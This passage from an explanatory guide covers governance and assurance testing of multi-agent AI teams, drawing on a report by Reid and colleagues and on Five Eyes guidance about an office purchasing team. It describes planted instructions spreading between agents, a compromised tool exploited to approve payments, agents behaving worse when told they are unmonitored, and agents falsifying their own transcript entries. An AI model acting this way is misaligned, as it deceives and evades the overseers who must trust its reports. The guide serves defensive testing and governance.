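Assurance in this sense tests the controls rather than the agents. If the planner ignores the false demand, the tester still has to trigger a payment to find out whether the bank's hold works.

The same kind of control can be classed as prevention or recovery, depending on which event counts as the failure. Reid and colleagues class a small set of permissions as a recovery control against instructions that spread between agents, because it limits what an infected agent can do. For agents that deal with the public, they class limits on tools and actions as prevention. A firm should write down which event it counts as the failure before labelling its controls, or it may count the same measure as two layers of protection.

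### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | What binds the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | The rules and the body that enforces them | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body for what passes between them |
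| Open environments | No rules that all the agents share | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, plus whatever volunteers build together |

In the federated tier, a firm can no longer prevent every failure alone. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order for which both agents hold the same record, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. A format check would accept the record, so the two firms have to agree on what the fields mean. A marketplace could require participants to make that agreement.

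Some failures in this tier benefit the firm whose agents cause them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate. A seller has little reason to look for such collusion among its own agents, so the marketplace has to require monitoring.

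Reid and colleagues advise deployers in open environments to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. A deployer can either restrict its own agent to a narrow job with few tools, or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Most of the infrastructure for the second option doesn't exist yet. For example, no organization issues identities for agents the way the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates that browsers use to verify websites.

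Without such identities, a supplier may have used its own agents to build its good reputation. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person. If browser agent 1 prefers the supplier that most other agents recommend, it may be counting the supplier's own agents, so the office firm is better off with the narrow job.

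### When the other side brings an agent

A firm can move up a tier without changing anything itself. Suppose a chair supplier runs a support chatbot designed and tested for human customers. When a customer sends an AI browser to the chat, an agent the supplier doesn't control becomes part of the system. Reid and colleagues warn that deployers may wrongly place such systems in the first tier.

The system is in the federated tier if the customer has logged in and accepted terms that the supplier can rely on, and in the open tier if the visitor is anonymous. The supplier could ask visitors to declare their agents, but it can't enforce this, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles meant to keep them out. So it makes sense to test the chatbot with agents acting as customers, whatever the terms of use require.

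The office team can change tiers in the same way when a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, which may already have happened. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, including a file that one writes and the other reads. Taken literally, this definition covers a product page that a supplier's pricing agent updates. On that reading, the team has been in the open tier since browser agent 1 first opened such a page, even though the firm governs all five members.

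### Four practices that teams strain

Reid and colleagues examine four management practices that become harder with several agents: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means finding out which agent caused an outcome and which person or organisation is responsible for that agent. It can fail because the record is incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record. Sometimes there is no decisive step. Browser agent 1 might round a price down, the document agent might leave out a delivery charge, and the planner might choose the supplier closest to the budget. Together, these small errors push the order over €4,000. Better records won't identify a single agent as the cause here, so the firm has to decide beforehand who answers for the team's purchases.

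If all five members use the same account, the record shows that the account paid but not which member made the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a separate identity, linked to a named owner. When agents from different firms interact, each firm can sign the log of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the firm to the record but doesn't prove that the events happened.

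Authorisation means each agent acts with someone's permission. An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and the system should recheck those permissions at every sensitive action. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the deal is with another company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

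Oversight requires people who can follow what the agents are doing and stop them. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of approvals per reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds the cap. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests. In an invented example, the buyer catches 19 of 20 planted errors when given plenty of time, but only 12 of 20 on a busy afternoon. The firm should then assume that its approval step catches 60% of such errors, because real requests also arrive on busy afternoons.

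Evaluation means checking whether the system is fit for its purpose. A firm has to test the assembled team for as many rounds as a real job would take. According to research that Reid and colleagues cite, models get worse at keeping information private as a conversation grows, so a test with a single exchange would make the team look safer than it is.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no established standard exists for evaluating a team, and that even deciding which agents and websites belong to the system under test is difficult. They add that risk assessors normally approve a defined list of activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. They suggest that a firm could instead judge an agent as it would an apprentice, on evidence that accumulates over time, but an agent can't be held answerable for its actions. They also note that data on failures are scarce because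 companies rarely publish the ones they discover internally.

The report also explains how teams fail much better than it shows how well the controls work, for which it gives few figures. For example, it recommends rephrasing messages between agents to disrupt the spread of planted instructions. In Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, though, agents reworded a malicious order and it still reached the robot. Rephrasing may stop instructions that depend on exact wording, but a deployer would have to test whether it stops any others.

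### What other guidance asks of teams

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). The guidance is more cautious than the Gradient Institute's framework. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad access.

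One of their scenarios closely resembles the office team. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

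The agencies recommend dividing a team into roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator (the member that acts), with clear boundaries between them. The office team mostly fits this pattern: the planner orchestrates, browser agent 2 and the document agent read, and the payment agent acts. Browser agent 1 is the exception, because it reads strangers' pages while logged in to accounts that let it order goods. Reviewers who checked the team against this recommendation alone would find that ability to order goods, which is the team's most dangerous permission apart from the payment agent's.

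The agencies also recommend a registry of approved agents, which the organisation regularly compares with the agents actually running. This would help companies such as ServiceNow's customers, whose agents can form a team without anyone deciding to build one. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had started all the agents itself and only the channel between them was unapproved. The agencies also ask for unified logs of all exchanges between agents, but such logs would not include a message board that nobody knows to record.

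The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute treat agreement between agents as a source of failure when the agents share a model or defer to each other. The two views are compatible if the approving agents run on different models and decide before seeing each other's verdicts.

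Reid and colleagues draw general guidance on agents from Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list from a community of security specialists. They cite the Singapore framework's advice to manage agents within an organisation's existing identity system instead of lending them employees' credentials, and to tag data with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff, much as CaMeL does. They cite the OWASP list to support checking permissions again at each sensitive action. OWASP also warns that attackers could exploit terms that two firms' agents understand differently, so someone could cause the confusion over the coffee order on purpose.

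Guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, is more general. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has a companion playbook, which Reid and colleagues cite for testing a system by deliberately introducing faults. The Five Eyes agencies refer to NIST's work on zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside its own network. For a team, this means the payment agent shouldn't accept an order merely because the planner sent it.

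None of this guidance is binding. The Five Eyes agencies word their advice as recommendations, and Reid and colleagues prescribe nothing. But a contract can make such measures mandatory, for example if a marketplace requires its sellers to log their agents' actions. Financial firms may also have to satisfy their own regulators.

The EU's AI Act is law, but its main duties for deployers concern uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Once those rules apply, a deployer of such a system will have to assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Buying office chairs isn't a high-risk use. The duties depend on the use rather than the number of agents, so the firm would take them on if it had the same five members screen job applications.

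### Testing in stages

A firm should learn some things about a team before release, though it can't learn everything then. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommended a gradual approach. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes this approach as progressive testing, which starts with controlled simulations and leads to monitored pilots. The 2026 framework adds that the first tests should involve few agents and few possible actions, with more introduced as the firm's confidence in the controls grows.

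For the office team, the stages could be:

1. The planner and one browser agent work on copies of supplier websites, with a fake card.
2. All five members work on the copies while testers introduce faults.
3. The team visits real sites but only drafts orders. An employee makes the purchases.
4. The team buys goods worth up to €200 from two suppliers, and the buyer approves each payment.
5. The limit rises to €4,000 and the number of suppliers grows.

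In the second stage, the tester should introduce faults where team members depend on each other. Reid and colleagues suggest making a sub-agent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result, delaying a reply or having two tools contradict each other. The tester then records whether the team stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers. For example, if browser agent 2 is unavailable, the planner should stop the purchase rather than treat a missing reply as confirmation.

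The third stage takes little effort, because comparing the team's choices with the employee's is enough to show what the team would have got wrong. It also exposes the team to real websites rather than imperfect copies.

Simulations can cause harm if they aren't isolated from outside systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The first two stages therefore need a network block that works even if the agents don't cooperate.

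The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Reid and colleagues describe a check in which testers run the same job several times and change only what they tell the agent about its situation. In separate versions of the prompt, they tell it that it is in a test, that it is in normal operation, or that nobody is monitoring. If the agent behaves worse when told that nobody is monitoring, good results from the simulation don't justify moving to real purchases.

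The agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy when it fails. The firm should decide which failures will trigger this before the pilot begins, while nobody yet has a reason to excuse one. For instance, it could return the team to only drafting orders after one payment to the wrong account.

### An assurance argument for the office team

An assurance argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, written down so that someone else can look for mistakes. The office firm might make this claim:

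*If any one member is compromised, the firm will pay only suppliers on its approved list and spend no more than €4,000 on a job, and the buyer can stop the team before its next payment.*

The claim can be true even if a member is fooled, and it doesn't cover whether the chairs are good or the price is the lowest. The first piece of evidence is the configuration. The bank, not the payment agent, enforces the limit and the list of accounts that may receive money, and no member can change either.

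The main test replaces each member of the team in turn with a compromised one. The replacement has the same permissions and channels as the original, but a tester, or a model the tester instructs, decides what it does. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of test for groups of organisations that share a framework, because testing each agent alone can't show how a compromise spreads. A single firm can run the test more easily because it controls every member.

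| Replaced member | What the stand-in attempts | What should stop it | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Orders a payment to an unknown account | The bank's list of approved accounts | An unnecessary purchase from an approved supplier |
| Browser agent 1 | Reports a false price, or orders on credit through a supplier account | A comparison with the checkout total; no credit on the account | The purchase of poor goods at the stated price |
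| Browser agent 2 | Disputes a correct price, or confirms a false one | Code that compares the recorded prices | A delayed order |
| Document agent | Puts new bank details in the shared folder | Payment details that come only from the approved list | The wrong model of printer |
| Payment agent | Pays twice, or chooses its own recipient | The bank's limit and list | One wrong payment to an approved supplier, within the limit |

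The office team as first described would fail this test if browser agent 1's supplier accounts allowed purchases on credit. The firm would have to remove the logins or have the suppliers switch off credit, and repeat the test. The last row would reveal another common mistake, which is to set the spending limit only in the payment agent's prompt, so that it disappears when the stand-in takes over.

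This test has a practical advantage over planting instructions on web pages because the tester doesn't need an attack that works on the current model. It measures what happens after a member has been fooled by any means, so it can reveal a missing control even when the model has become better at resisting attacks.

The claim covers only one compromised member, but one planted text could take over both browser agents. The five members form ten pairs, and the firm could test them all. If it has time for only one more combination, it should replace the three readers together, since a supplier can reach all of them with a page and a quotation.

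### Logs that lead back to the cause

The next piece of evidence is a log from which someone can reconstruct a purchase. Suppose the payment agent has tried to pay €1,800 for twelve chairs. The log should record that the payment agent acted on an order from the planner, that the planner relied on a price of €150 from browser agent 1, and that browser agent 1 took this price from a particular page. The log should also include a copy of the page, because the supplier can change the price later.

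Reid and colleagues recommend recording what each member inferred as well as what it received. If the page gave €210 and browser agent 1 reported €150, the error began with that agent. If the agent reported €150 excluding delivery and the planner recorded €150 in total, the error began with the planner. The record should also include the permission each member used and its model version, since a provider may answer some requests with an older model.

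The firm can use the replacement test to check the log. The tester knows which member was the stand-in, so the firm can give the log to an employee who doesn't know and ask where the trouble started. If the employee identifies the stand-in in at least eight of ten runs, luck is a very poor explanation, because someone guessing among five members would do that well in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten runs. The firm should also record how long each answer takes, because a log that needs two days of study is of little use while the team is still buying things.

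The members must not be able to edit this record, because they might falsify it, as the OpenAI agents did with entries in their own transcripts. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. An accurate log may still mislead a reader if it shows only that an authorised agent made an authorised payment, as in the agencies' procurement scenario, so the entry should include the request that led to the action.

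### A shutdown that someone has tried

The last part of the claim is that the buyer can stop the team. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, because otherwise they may continue without supervision. But a compromised planner may not pass the signal on, so the firm also needs to give the buyer a way to end every session and block the card from outside the team.

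The firm should test the shutdown at inconvenient moments, such as just after the planner has ordered a payment or while a browser agent is on a checkout page. The tester measures how long the team keeps acting after the shutdown signal and checks for agents that are still running. The tester should then repeat the test with a stand-in planner that ignores the signal. As a backup, Reid and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed lifespan, so that it stops even if everyone has forgotten about it.

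A related test lowers the spending limit from €4,000 to €2,000 in the middle of a job. If the team still pays €2,280 for the chairs, it has made the same mistake as the purchasing agent with the servers.

Stopping the team doesn't undo what it has done. A supplier that has accepted an order may already have shipped it, so the firm needs to know its cancellation rights in advance. Planted text may also remain in the shared folder and compromise the team again after a restart. The test should therefore end with the firm restoring an earlier copy of the folder and running a normal purchase.

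### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the firm runs 300 tests and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a team that fails rarely may get through 300 runs by luck. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

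The tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean ten failures a day at 1,000 tasks a day. When no run fails, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The effect of a 1% failure rate depends on how many purchases the team makes. If the office team makes 250 a year, two or three will fail. If each failure costs the full €4,000, the firm loses about €10,000 a year. The firm might accept that risk or keep the buyer's approval in place, but it couldn't decide knowing only that the team passed 300 tests.

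Replacement tests make better use of the same number of runs. In the earlier illustration, a job with twenty readings had an 18% chance of compromising at least one member. Suppose the controls stop the stand-in in all 300 runs for each member, so that at most about 1% of compromises get through. If only one member is compromised at a time, the chance of a harmful job is at most about 0.18 × 0.01, or 0.18%. At 1,000 jobs a day, that is at most about two failures a day instead of ten. But the 18% is invented, and a firm that underestimates how often its members are fooled will also underestimate its failures.

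The bound also requires independent runs. If the firm tests 30 pages ten times each, and a page either always fools the team or never does, it has only 30 independent results, which raises the upper bound from 1% to 9.5%. This is a realistic concern because Fable 5.1's failures in Anthropic's browser test were concentrated in a few environments. The firm will usually learn more from testing new pages than from repeating the same ones.

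The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts, because it describes how often the team fails under conditions like those in the test, and an attacker looks for different conditions. Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed how much the failure rate can then change. Replacement testing helps because it assumes the attacker has already taken over a member, but a scripted stand-in that tries only one fraudulent payment is a weak opponent. A skilled person who knows the controls should play the compromised member and try to get around them.

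A model update makes the old results unreliable, because the 300 runs used the previous version. The provider may update the model without the firm asking. Conditions outside the team also change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same places.

After each update, the firm needs to repeat any test that depends on a member noticing a false price or refusing an instruction. It needs to retest the bank's spending limit and list of approved accounts only when it changes the settings or the members' permissions, because these controls work the same way whichever model runs the payment agent. A firm that can't afford another 300 runs every time its provider releases a model should base as much of its claim as possible on the bank's controls.
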